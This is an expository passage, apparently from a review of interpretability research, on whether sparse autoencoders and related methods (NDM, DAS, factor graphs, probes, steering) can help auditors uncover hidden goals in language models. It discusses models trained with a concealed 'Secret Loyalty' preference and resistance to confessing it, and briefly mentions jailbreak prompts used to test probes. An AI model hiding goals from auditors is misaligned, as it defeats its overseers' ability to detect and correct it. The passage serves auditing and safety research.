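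By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. Larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. The fraction of features found in only one dictionary fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the others.

Many, but not all, of the unshared features were hard to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The feature paired with it in the second SAE pointed in a nearly unrelated direction, so an auditor who had trained only that SAE could easily have missed the concept.

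The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs, and earlier work on GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap using ReLU SAEs with smaller dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one useful way to divide up activations rather than as a complete list of the features a model uses.

Two SAEs with identical dictionaries can still disagree about which features are active. With the three directions from the first example, the activation (1, 1) equals the first direction plus the second. It also equals 0.25 times the first plus 1.25 times the third. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activation exactly. Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow this ambiguity for any encoder, and their measurements suggest that it matters in practice. Matched directions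 from two TopK runs on Pythia-160M had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, but on the same input, the features active in both runs averaged only 40% of those active in either.

Allowing negative strengths raised this overlap to 63%. A variant with a more powerful encoder had the lowest reconstruction error but an overlap of 38%. Improving the reconstruction therefore doesn't necessarily make the features more reproducible.

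### The encoder and the shape of a concept

The choice of σ adds a further assumption, about the shape of the region that each concept occupies. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives this assumption from the set of activations on which a feature can be active. With a ReLU, feature i is active when wᵢᵀh + bᵢ is positive, where wᵢ is its row of W, so the activations that activate it are those on one side of a flat boundary. For the feature to respond to one concept alone, this boundary has to separate that concept from all the others. The same holds for JumpReLU, a variant that sets strengths below a threshold to zero.

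Suppose three concepts lie along one direction, at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. Any flat boundary that puts the middle concept on the active side of a ReLU feature also puts at least one of the others there, so no single ReLU feature can pick out the middle concept.

TopK instead keeps only the k largest feature activations. Each feature is active in a set of wedges, so TopK suits concepts that differ in angle. But using the same k for every input amounts to assuming that all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

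Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters, each representing one concept. The first test used two-dimensional data in which a straight line could separate one cluster from the rest but could not separate another. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on every example of a concept and on nothing else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on the separable cluster and at most about 0.5 on the other. The second test used five clusters with dimensions from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, so any fixed k was too small for some clusters or larger than others needed.

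Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE whose features respond to an activation's distance from learned points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the first test, and its best features matched the parts of speech perfectly in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar. This SAE also makes an assumption, that distance separates the concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that it suits every case. They tested only concepts that exclude one another, so each activation belonged to one cluster.

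### Subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible

An SAE feature often corresponds to one value of a variable, such as "the previous token is *under*", rather than to the whole variable, "the previous token". DAS finds subspaces that hold whole variables, but it needs a causal model. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) uses a method called neighbor distance minimization (NDM) to look for such subspaces without a causal model.

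One approach starts from the observation that the values of a variable exclude one another. If the subject of a sentence is Alice, it can't also be Bob. A model never needs two of these values at once, so it can store them in overlapping directions with little interference. Values of different variables do occur together, and overlap between them would cause interference, so ideally each variable would have its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

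Huang and Hahn checked this on a small network that had to compress 40 features into 12 numbers. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one in each group was active at a time. After training, features from the same group overlapped, while features from different groups were at right angles.

NDM uses the distance between neighbouring points to find such subspaces from activations alone. Suppose one variable has three values, each stored as a direction in a plane with varying strength, and a second variable uses a line perpendicular to that plane. The activations fall on three lines when projected onto the correct plane, but spread over an area when projected onto a plane that mixes the two variables. Points on a line have closer neighbours than the same number of points spread over an area. For 100 random points, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about 0.005 on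 a line of length 1 and about 0.05 in a 1 × 1 square.

NDM rotates every activation hₙ with a trained matrix U, so that gₙ = U hₙ, and divides the rotated coordinates into blocks. Write gₙ⁽ˢ⁾ for the part of gₙ in block s. The method looks for the rotation that minimises

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist( gₙ⁽ˢ⁾, its nearest neighbour in block s )

where N is the number of activations. U has to be orthogonal, which means that it can rotate and reflect the space but not shrink it. Otherwise the method could reduce every distance by shrinking the activations.

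NDM also has a statistical interpretation. Distances between neighbours give a rough estimate of entropy, a measure of how spread out a variable is. The total dependence among the blocks equals the sum of their entropies minus the entropy of the whole activation. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole, so reducing the sum of the blocks' entropies reduces the dependence. This gives some reason to use NDM even when features don't form groups of mutually exclusive values.

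Gradient descent can't determine the number and size of the blocks, so Huang and Hahn begin with many small blocks of equal size and train U for a while. They then estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks, which measures how much knowing one block reveals about the other, and divide it by the pair's combined number of dimensions. If the result is above a threshold, they merge the two blocks and continue training. They stop when no pair is above the threshold. On the small network, this recovered the two groups almost perfectly, as two blocks of six dimensions. On larger artificial examples, the rotation sometimes got stuck and left blocks that mixed two groups.

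#### Tests on language models

For GPT-2 small, Huang and Hahn used two tasks whose mechanisms earlier researchers had mapped. They chose five pieces of information that the model was known to carry at particular layers, such as the previous token, the position of the subject and the last two digits of a year. For each one, they prepared pairs of inputs that differed in that information and swapped one subspace at a time. If a single subspace holds the information, swapping that subspace should have a large effect and swapping any other should have almost none. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is equal across subspaces and close to 1 when one subspace accounts for nearly all of it. Huang and Hahn regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory.

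| Subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| NDM | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| Principal components (directions of greatest variation), better of two arrangements | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The averages combine the raw effects with two versions that adjust for the size of the subspace and for how much its activations vary. On the raw effects alone, the SAE clusters did better than NDM for the subject's name (0.74 against 0.50) and on one of the two tests of the subject's position (0.73 against 0.63). Huang and Hahn also chose the NDM training settings shown in the table by how well they scored on these same tests, so NDM might score lower on a new task. The tests also needed a known mechanism. They show that NDM can put a variable in one subspace, but an auditor would still have to find out which subspace and what it holds.

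To interpret a subspace, Huang and Hahn take one activation, search about a million others for those with similar values in the subspace, and read the texts they came from. In the residual stream after one GPT-2 layer, they found separate subspaces for the current token, the previous token, the position in the text and the topic. These meanings were mostly consistent across inputs, although some small subspaces had no clear interpretation.

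The experiments also covered models with 1.5 to 2 billion parameters, whose mechanisms nobody has mapped in detail. The model read a text stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, then completed a sentence about his prize. It could copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics" from training. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose the copied answer about 60% of the time. Replacing the value of one 256-dimensional subspace with its value from a text about an invented person, about whom the model could recall nothing, raised this to 100%. Replacing it with its value from a text that disrupted only the copying had almost no effect. Another subspace, with 64 dimensions, affected copying but not recall.

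Huang and Hahn acknowledge that the division is coarse. In the language models, the starting blocks have at least 32 dimensions and can only grow, so NDM can't isolate a variable that uses one or two directions. Huang and Hahn expect models to store variables with few values, such as sentiment, in much smaller subspaces. The carry in addition could be another such variable.

The merging rule also makes audits harder because it could combine variables that the auditor needs to tell apart. A variable for Russian interests and a variable for the mere mention of Russia would share a lot of information, so NDM could place them in one subspace.

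### Factors that connect the neurons

NDM divides the activation at one layer into subspaces, but it doesn't show how a variable in one layer produces a variable in the next. Saulus and colleagues try to learn the variables and their connections together. They assume that the graph of influences between neurons has low rank, meaning that a few shared factors account for all of its connections.

They record which neurons influence which in a matrix A, where Aᵢⱼ = 1 if neuron i influences neuron j. They then look for two smaller matrices. Qᵢₖ = 1 if neuron i feeds into factor k, and Rⱼₖ = 1 if factor k feeds into neuron j. The relation between them is

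A = Q ◇ Rᵀ

The symbol ◇ stands for a Boolean matrix product, so Aᵢⱼ is 1 if one or more factors lead from neuron i to neuron j.

For example, take three neurons in an early layer (X₁, X₂, X₃), three in a later layer (X₄, X₅, X₆) and two factors. X₁ and X₂ feed Z₁, which feeds X₄ and X₅. X₂ and X₃ feed Z₂, which feeds X₅ and X₆. The influences from the early layer to the later one are then:

| | X₄ | X₅ | X₆ |
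|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The corresponding rows of Q are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and the rows of Rᵀ are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The row for X₂ has a 1 wherever either row of Rᵀ does.

Suppose we have only the table and want to recover the factors. X₁ and X₃ each feed only one factor, so each one's row shows exactly what its factor influences. Neurons like these are called anchors. We can spot them because their rows are minimal, meaning no other non-zero row has its 1s in only some of the same places. The row for X₂ is not minimal, since it includes all the 1s from the other two. The columns work the same way, and X₄ and X₆ are the anchors on the output side.

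Without anchors, the same influences can have several explanations. Suppose neuron X₁ influences two later neurons, X₃ and X₄, while neuron X₂ influences only X₄. One factor could connect X₁ to both X₃ and X₄, and another could connect X₂ to X₄. Alternatively, one factor could connect X₁ to X₃, and another could connect both X₁ and X₂ to X₄. Both explanations have two factors and produce the same matrix.

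Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor has at least one anchor on each side, the factorisation is unique apart from the numbering of the factors. They also prove that the graph over factors is a valid causal abstraction, so fixing a neuron's value gives the same result as some change to the factors. Both results are for a known matrix A. Learning A from data requires further assumptions, including that no unmeasured variable influences several of the neurons.

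The values of the factors are less certain than their connections. For example, we could cube a factor's value and take the cube root wherever a later neuron uses it, without affecting any neuron. Saulus and colleagues prove that if each factor is a linear function of the neurons that feed it, only its scale and zero point remain undetermined, though the factor is still unnamed.

In practice, the method trains a model to predict each neuron from its parents in a candidate graph. The graph must have no cycles, every factor must have its anchors, and the number of connections must stay below a limit. In simulations with known factors and at least partly linear mechanisms, the average correlation between the learned factors and the true ones was 0.83. Randomly mixing the true factors still gave correlations of roughly 0.64 to 0.70 in the settings where Saulus and colleagues reported it, so the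 method's advantage over an arbitrary mixture was smaller than 0.83 alone might suggest.

In a small neural network experiment, Saulus and colleagues trained five networks, each with 96 hidden neurons, to decide whether a number up to a million is divisible by 6. A person might do this by checking whether the number is even and whether its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The researchers applied their method to the networks' activations to extract three factors. On a measure of dependence that also counts non-linear relationships, the factors' agreement with concepts relevant to the task averaged 0.72, compared with 0.07 for irrelevant ones such as divisibility by 7.

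One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number is even. The evidence for divisibility by 3 was weaker, at 0.32 on the dependence measure. Saulus and colleagues can't tell whether the method failed to find that variable or the networks used a shortcut that works only up to a million. They also compared the factors only with concepts they had thought of in advance, so a factor for an unexpected shortcut would have had no concept to match.

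The paper lists other gaps. The theory requires the true number of factors, which an auditor wouldn't know. The method hasn't yet been tried on a language model, and no test has yet shown whether changing a discovered factor changes a network's behaviour as predicted.

### Why activations alone fit many decompositions

A variable is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions leave only one answer, apart from trivial differences such as numbering. Without assumptions, even unlimited data can leave many answers. Suppose an activation has two independent components, z₁ for sentiment and z₂ for topic, at right angles to each other. Both follow the same bell curve centred on 0. Now define

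u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The new components are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Each one mixes sentiment with topic, but there is no basis in the activations for preferring z₁ and z₂ over the new ones.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2018) proves that any set of two or more independent factors with a smooth enough distribution can be mixed in infinitely many ways into new factors that produce exactly the same observations. A method that has only the observations can't tell which set of factors produced them, so it must be wrong for at least one set. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that real data may have structure that this proof ignores, which may lead some methods to the right factors.

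Sparsity is one such structure. If z₁ and z₂ are each 0 most of the time, most non-zero activations lie on one of the two original axes. On those activations, u₁ and u₂ are both non-zero, so the original pair gives a sparser description and can be distinguished from u₁ and u₂. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs will nearly agree if both reconstruct the activations accurately, features that are active together point in sufficiently different directions, and features occur in varied combinations.

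The last condition can easily fail in an audit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. If every prompt the auditor collected triggered both the "Secret Loyalty" preference and the trained resistance to confessing, an SAE might have a single feature for both. Prompts that trigger only one would help, but the auditor would first have to suspect that there are two things to separate.

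Agreement between runs is a reasonable first check on a claimed discovery. Nelson and colleagues call it a "bare minimum", because two runs that find different mechanisms can't both have found the true one. But sparsity may produce the same "blue square" feature in every run even if the model stores colour and shape separately. This matters less to an auditor who uses a feature to find suspicious transcripts, since the auditor can judge the feature by the transcripts it finds. Claiming that the model has a loyalty variable also requires evidence about how the model uses it.

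Interventions can provide some evidence for choosing between two decompositions that fit the activations equally well. In the bell-curve example, suppose later layers use only z₁. Swapping z₁ between two inputs would change the output, but swapping z₂ would not. Swapping either u₁ or u₂ would generally change it. Testing a discovered feature this way again requires a named variable and a predicted output, so the test is supervised. If a search returns no feature for loyalty, there is nothing to swap. The model may have no such variable, or the variable may not fit the method's assumption.

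## How much accuracy do dictionaries give up when the variable is known?

Researchers can check whether a dictionary misses variables that the model has by taking a variable that a supervised method has already located, such as the continent a city is in, and trying to locate it again using only an SAE's features. SAEs usually do worse than supervised methods in these comparisons. Whether they would also miss a variable that nobody has named depends on why they do worse.

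### Swapping a known variable

The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues includes two tasks on which DAS works reasonably well. In one, ARC (Easy), the model answers school science questions with four options. The proposed causal model first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up the letter beside it. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D and the third is correct, while the source question labels its options Q to T and the first is correct. Copying the position from the source into the base should make the model answer A, the letter of the base question's first option. Copying the letter should make it answer Q. Copying both variables also gives Q, so it fails the test for position.

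The other task, RAVEL, uses facts about cities. The 2024 paper that introduced it had already found that DAS did better than SAEs on an older model. If the base prompt asks for the continent of Paris and the source text is about Tokyo, swapping the continent should change the answer from Europe to Asia, but swapping the country should leave it as Europe. Half the base prompts ask about the swapped attribute and half about another, so a swap with no effect would score about 50%.

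Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with masks over neurons and masks over SAE features. As in Boundless DAS, each neuron or feature gets a weight that sets how much of its value comes from the source, and training pushes the weights towards 0 or 1. The SAEs came from the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. As a baseline, they also copied the full activation vector.

At each layer, they kept the token position with the highest score. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in per cent, averaged over all layers, with the best layer in brackets.

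| Model and variable | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked SAE features | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, answer position | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Gemma-2, answer letter | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Llama-3.1, answer position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Llama-3.1, answer letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Gemma-2, continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
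| Gemma-2, country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Gemma-2, language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Llama-3.1, country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Llama-3.1, language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

On average, SAE features scored 14 to 22 points below DAS on the science questions and 8 to 11 points below on the cities. They also scored below plain neurons in every row, by 1 to 14 points. The averages include layers where the variable may not be present, so they favour a method that works at many depths.

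Even at the best layer, DAS doesn't always score highest. For Gemma-2's answer letter, it reached 94%, compared with 99% for masked neurons and 100% for the full vector. The answer letter is an easy target because the activation at the last layer and last token determines the model's next word, so copying all of it is bound to copy the answer. Mueller and colleagues limited DAS to half as many directions as the activation has numbers, which may explain its lower score.

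The answer position is a better test. SAE features did worse than the full vector when each was measured in its best layer (70% against 74% on Gemma-2, and 67% against 72% on Llama-3.1). An SAE reconstructs the activation imperfectly, so the researchers add the base input's reconstruction error back after swapping features. Whatever the dictionary failed to represent therefore keeps its base value, even when every feature is swapped. SAE features may have done worse because that error contains information about the answer position, although the training may also have found a poor mask.

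Mueller and colleagues trained the mask on the named variable, so the SAE scores measure the quality of the dictionary's units, not its usefulness for discovery. An auditor who doesn't know the variable can't train that mask, so Gemma-2's 54% for the answer position is optimistic for them. The benchmark doesn't measure interpretability, and individual neurons are hard to interpret, so their advantage wouldn't help the auditor much either.

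### How high the ceiling is

Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a "skyline", a target for unsupervised methods. But DAS can use any subspace, while a dictionary has to build each activation from a fixed set of directions. A gap in accuracy between them could mean that activations don't break down into such directions, or that they do but the SAE learned the wrong ones.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda separated these explanations in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) by building a dictionary from labels. They used the Mary-and-John task on GPT-2 small, where each prompt has known attributes, such as who the subject is and which name comes first. In one version, the vector for an attribute's value is the average activation over prompts with that value, minus the average over all prompts. If the overall average were (2, 1) and the average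 over prompts with John as the subject were (3, 1), John's vector would be (1, 0). Adding the vectors for a prompt's attributes to the overall average approximates the prompt's activation, much as an SAE does by adding up its active features.

These supervised dictionaries approximated the activations well and let the researchers edit single attributes. SAEs found features related to the task, but edits using them controlled the model less well. Since a dictionary could work on this task, the weakness was in what the SAEs had learned. Makelov and colleagues also saw SAEs lose one concept because another had a slightly larger magnitude, even though the lost concept affected the output. An unknown variable could easily be lost in the same way, since a hidden preference may affect the activation only slightly but the answer a lot.

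The best achievable accuracy may also be higher than DAS suggests. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on the benchmark's scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team entered the part on locating variables, with two non-linear extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the features through tanh, a function that compresses large values. The other also uses a small neural network during training.

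On Llama-3.1, the simpler version raised the average for continent from 75% to 84%, for country from 58% to 70% and for language from 63% to 72%. The version with the extra network scored almost the same. Gains were smaller on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, where the network version raised the score for answer position from 77% to 81%. Scores for the carry in addition remained low, at 53% for the simpler version and 54% for DAS.

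If these gains are real, SAE features trail the best supervised method on Llama-3.1's continent variable by 20 points instead of 11. Arad and colleagues warn that the new functions may have learned the variable themselves, and they ask for further controls. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this problem with unrestricted functions. Until someone runs those controls, plain DAS is the safer upper bound to compare against. Nobody entered an improved dictionary in the shared task, so it doesn't show whether better SAEs would narrow the gap.

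### Detecting a known concept

A detector only has to predict whether a concept is present, not change the output. Peng and colleagues summarise two large comparisons from 2025. For one of them, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one set of classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token and another on the strengths of SAE features. They also tested small training sets, unbalanced classes and wrong labels, where a few meaningful features might have helped. The SAE features didn't add predictive power in any of these settings.

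The second comparison is *AxBench*, a benchmark of 500 concepts. It tested several ways of distinguishing generated texts that contain a concept from those that don't, mostly using the activations of Gemma-2-2B. Four simple methods beat the SAE, including logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model whether the concept was present.

Peng and colleagues offer an explanation for such results. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier that uses SAE features starts at a disadvantage. This is a good reason to expect SAEs to perform worse when labels are plentiful and the test data resembles the training data.

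In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team looked for a case where the disadvantage might not matter. A probe on the full activation can rely on accidental differences between the two classes of training examples. A sparse probe, which may use only a few SAE features, is less able to do this. The team therefore expected sparse probes to generalize better to unfamiliar data.

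The concept was harmful intent, meaning that the user wants help with something harmful. The team trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, using activations from Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some test prompts contained kinds of jailbreaks (instructions designed to get around a model's refusals) that weren't in the training data. Others looked harmful, but the user wanted something innocent, such as putting the text in capitals.

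The ordinary probe was close to perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Sparse probes with five or more features were also close to perfect on familiar prompts, but they did worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Probes using a single feature did worse than the ordinary probe. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations narrowed the difference but did not eliminate it.

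The SAEs' features did help by revealing accidental formatting differences, such as endings in brackets, between the harmful and harmless training prompts. The team hadn't been looking for these differences. It removed them before the comparison, which probably also helped the ordinary probe. The team thinks it could have found them without an SAE, given more time.

### What a sparse probe can test

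Neel Nanda, a member of the team, discussed these results publicly with Samuel Marks, another interpretability researcher. Nanda distinguished three early hopes for SAEs: that they would find things nobody had thought to look for, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. He thought the first was still promising and said the team had tested the other two.

Marks disagreed about what the experiment had tested. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. This could be false, and a sparse probe might not generalise better than an ordinary one, even if the dictionary contained every concept in the model. For example, a perfect dictionary might have separate features for weapons, fraud, self-harm and dozens of other dangers. A probe limited to five of them would miss some harmful requests, although every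 feature was correct.

Nanda replied that he would have accepted slightly worse scores, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Either the model has no single concept of harmful intent, or the SAEs had learned it badly. He added that the probing experiment was only one reason he had lost confidence in SAEs. Attempts at other tasks had also failed, and SAEs were known to have faults such as absorption and missing features.

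Another reader of the post suggested that the model might use a concept that agrees with the human label almost all the time but isn't quite the same. A feature for the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on human labels, even though an auditor would prefer the feature. The reader proposed predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, instead of the human label.

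Marks's argument and the reader's both make poor detection weaker evidence of a poor dictionary, but they apply less to the swapping results. The swapping score depends on what the model outputs, and DAS found subspaces that control the continent and the answer position fairly well. The mask could also use as many features as it needed. The remaining gap is therefore better evidence than poor detection that the SAEs represent those variables imperfectly.

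### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* also tests steering, such as making the model include the Golden Gate Bridge in its answer when a user asks where to go today. To steer with an SAE, *AxBench* found the feature that best predicted the concept and strengthened it. Prompting the model to include the concept and fine-tuning it on suitable answers both worked better. *AxBench* also introduced ReFT-r1, a dictionary trained with concept labels, which was competitive at both detection and steering.

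Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this test undersold SAEs. They describe how it scores answers. A language model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept, and the three ratings combine into

3 / (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. A method therefore scores poorly if it forces the concept into the answer but makes the text less fluent.

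Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that many SAE features had poor descriptions. *AxBench* used descriptions written by a language model, so a feature could steer effectively towards something other than what its description said. They instead labelled features with tags from Stack Exchange, question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active and checked how well this predicted each tag. They discarded features with little measured effect on the output and tags with fewer than 50 posts, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of feature and tag. They also chose a separate steering strength for each pair, whereas *AxBench* had used one strength for all features.

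With these changes, steering Gemma-2-9B through SAE features clearly improved on the earlier SAE scores. For several of the eleven sites, it matched the *AxBench* result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. SAEs still scored below prompting, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that they "can outperform simple baselines". Jørgensen and Hansen, who call feature steering "an exercise in controlled damage", consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair because developers train language models to follow prompts.

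The improvement shows that some SAE directions have the effects a good label would predict. Performance fell only modestly without the filter for effects on the output, so matching features to tags was often enough to find features that could change the output. But the procedure used labels to select its concepts as well as its features. It kept only the best matches, so the results show how good the dictionary is when it has a suitable feature and leave out the tags for which it has none. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that their minimum number of posts may also favour popular topics, which an SAE is more likely to have learned. These choices are fine for testing whether SAEs can steer, but they can exclude rare concepts with no matching feature, which are the ones an auditor needs to worry about.

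### Does losing on known variables predict missing unknown ones?

In their 2025 paper, Peng and colleagues point out that the failures came from tasks where someone specifies the concept in advance. Many other methods can use a specified concept, but few can list concepts that nobody specified. A later version, *Position*, which Peng, Movva and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2026, drops "Not to Act on Known Concepts" from the title. Its abstract says only that SAEs "may be less effective" when the concept is specified in advance, which is easier to reconcile with results like Jørgensen and Hansen's.

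Their evidence for discovery comes partly from generating hypotheses about text data, and partly from work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who used a method closely related to SAEs to study how a language model produces its answers. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active as soon as that line was finished, well before the model wrote "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Interventions supported the conclusion that the model had planned the rhyme. For 36 + 59, they found features for a final digit of 5 and for adding roughly 40 and 50, neither of which someone who had proposed a carry variable would have been looking for.

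Peng and colleagues add that unreliable features can still be useful for discovery. A feature that misses half the cases is a bad detector, but it may still suggest the right hypothesis, which the researcher can then test separately. Suppose a model's preference for Russia affects its answers to 100 out of 1,000 prompts, and a feature is active on 60 of those prompts and on 20 of the others. The feature misses 40% of the cases, but three-quarters of the prompts that activate it involve the preference, so an auditor who reads a sample of them has a good chance of noticing the pattern.

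This addresses the worry about blurred features, but not missing ones. If the SAE has no feature for the preference, the auditor never forms the hypothesis, and no later test reveals the gap. Average accuracy can't distinguish the two cases. A dictionary could lose ten points because every variable is slightly blurred, which would hardly affect discovery, or because some variables are absent, which would prevent their discovery. The useful measure for discovery is the share of variables with at least one recognisable feature, which none of these comparisons reports.

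Some causes of the accuracy loss probably carry over to unknown variables. If the answer position is partly in the reconstruction error, a hidden goal could be too. If the continent is spread over several features, a trained mask can select them together, but an auditor reading them one at a time may see only parts of it. Continents and answer positions are also favourable test cases because they are familiar concepts, whereas the preference in *AuditBench* is narrow, and SAEs recover rare directions less reliably than common ones. A dictionary that scores well on known variables could therefore still miss an unknown one, and a poor score is a reason to doubt it will find one, especially when even a trained mask can't recover the known variable.

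Still, DAS needs a known variable, so without one, the fair comparison is between SAEs and other ways of generating hypotheses. One member of the DeepMind team thinks it is unclear whether SAEs do this better than methods that use only the model's inputs and outputs, which need no access to activations and no expensive training beforehand. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs produced better hypotheses than prompting or topic models, but its task was to explain patterns in a collection of texts. The result is encouraging for audits but isn't direct evidence about a model's hidden goals.

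The division into known and unknown concepts also leaves out a case that Marks considers more important than either, in which the researcher can name the concept but has no data that isolates it. He attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest to this case. His example is a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies and relies partly on gender. A researcher who reads the feature descriptions can switch off the gender features without any examples labelled for gender. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too, which makes the example less impressive but doesn't refute the idea.

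An auditor whose questions about Russian interests all mention Russia might be in this position. A probe trained on those questions can't separate the interests from the mention, but an SAE might have a feature for each. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, because researchers could put the same effort into making better data. The doubt seems reasonable in this case, because the auditor could ask about topics that affect Russian interests, such as gas prices or Arctic shipping, without naming Russia. It is harder to see what better data would look like for Marks's other example, a model that gives people answers that match their beliefs instead of its own.

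## How is the relevant feature picked out of thousands of candidates?

A researcher who wants to switch off the gender features in a classifier of biographies must first find them in dictionaries with tens of thousands of features each. Reading every description would take too long, so researchers rank the features by something they can measure, read the descriptions near the top and test the features that look relevant. The measure depends on whether they have a behaviour, a set of outcomes or a second model to compare with.

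### Ranking by effect on an output

If the behaviour is known, a researcher can express it as a number m and ask how much each feature changes it. For example, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied how a small model chooses between "is" and "are" after "The teacher". Here m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". They define a feature's indirect effect as

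IE = m(feature set to its value on "The teachers") − m(feature left alone)

If there is no second input to take a value from, they set the feature to zero.

Measuring exactly how changing each feature affects the metric m would take a separate run for every feature. A faster method estimates the effect by multiplying the slope of m with respect to the feature by the change in the feature's value. Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for all features at once. If a feature has a value of 2 and the slope is 0.3, switching the feature off should change m by about 0.3 × (0 − 2) = −0.6.

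The estimate fails if the effect levels off. Suppose m rises by 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At strength 3 the slope is 0, so the estimate is 0, but switching the feature off would lower m by 1. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slopes at ten points between the old and new values. In this example, that gives an estimate of −1.2, which is much closer to the true change of −1.

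Their classifier experiment used this score on a problem where the labels couldn't identify the right features. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in the training data was male and every nurse was female, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. On a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, the classifier got the profession right 62% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time.

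The researchers ranked features by their effect on the classifier's accuracy, and 67 were above the cutoff. For each one, they read texts that activated it and looked at which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and switched those off. The table compares the results, in per cent. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy in predicting profession among the four combinations of gender and profession.

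| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features off, chosen by reading | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

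Choosing features by reading them worked about as well as choosing them with gender labels, and retraining brought the classifier close to one trained on balanced data. The effect score alone could not have separated gender features from profession features, because both helped predict the training labels. It shortened the list enough for researchers to read the features and separate the two kinds themselves. But the researchers knew that gender was the problem, so the experiment doesn't show how often someone without that knowledge would make the same choices.

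An auditor studying a model that gives slanted policy answers could use the same score, setting m to the log-probability of a slanted answer minus that of a balanced one. The highest-scoring features would probably include ones for the topic and the writing style, as well as any for the underlying preference. The auditor would have to read through the features to tell them apart.

### Ranking by a recorded outcome

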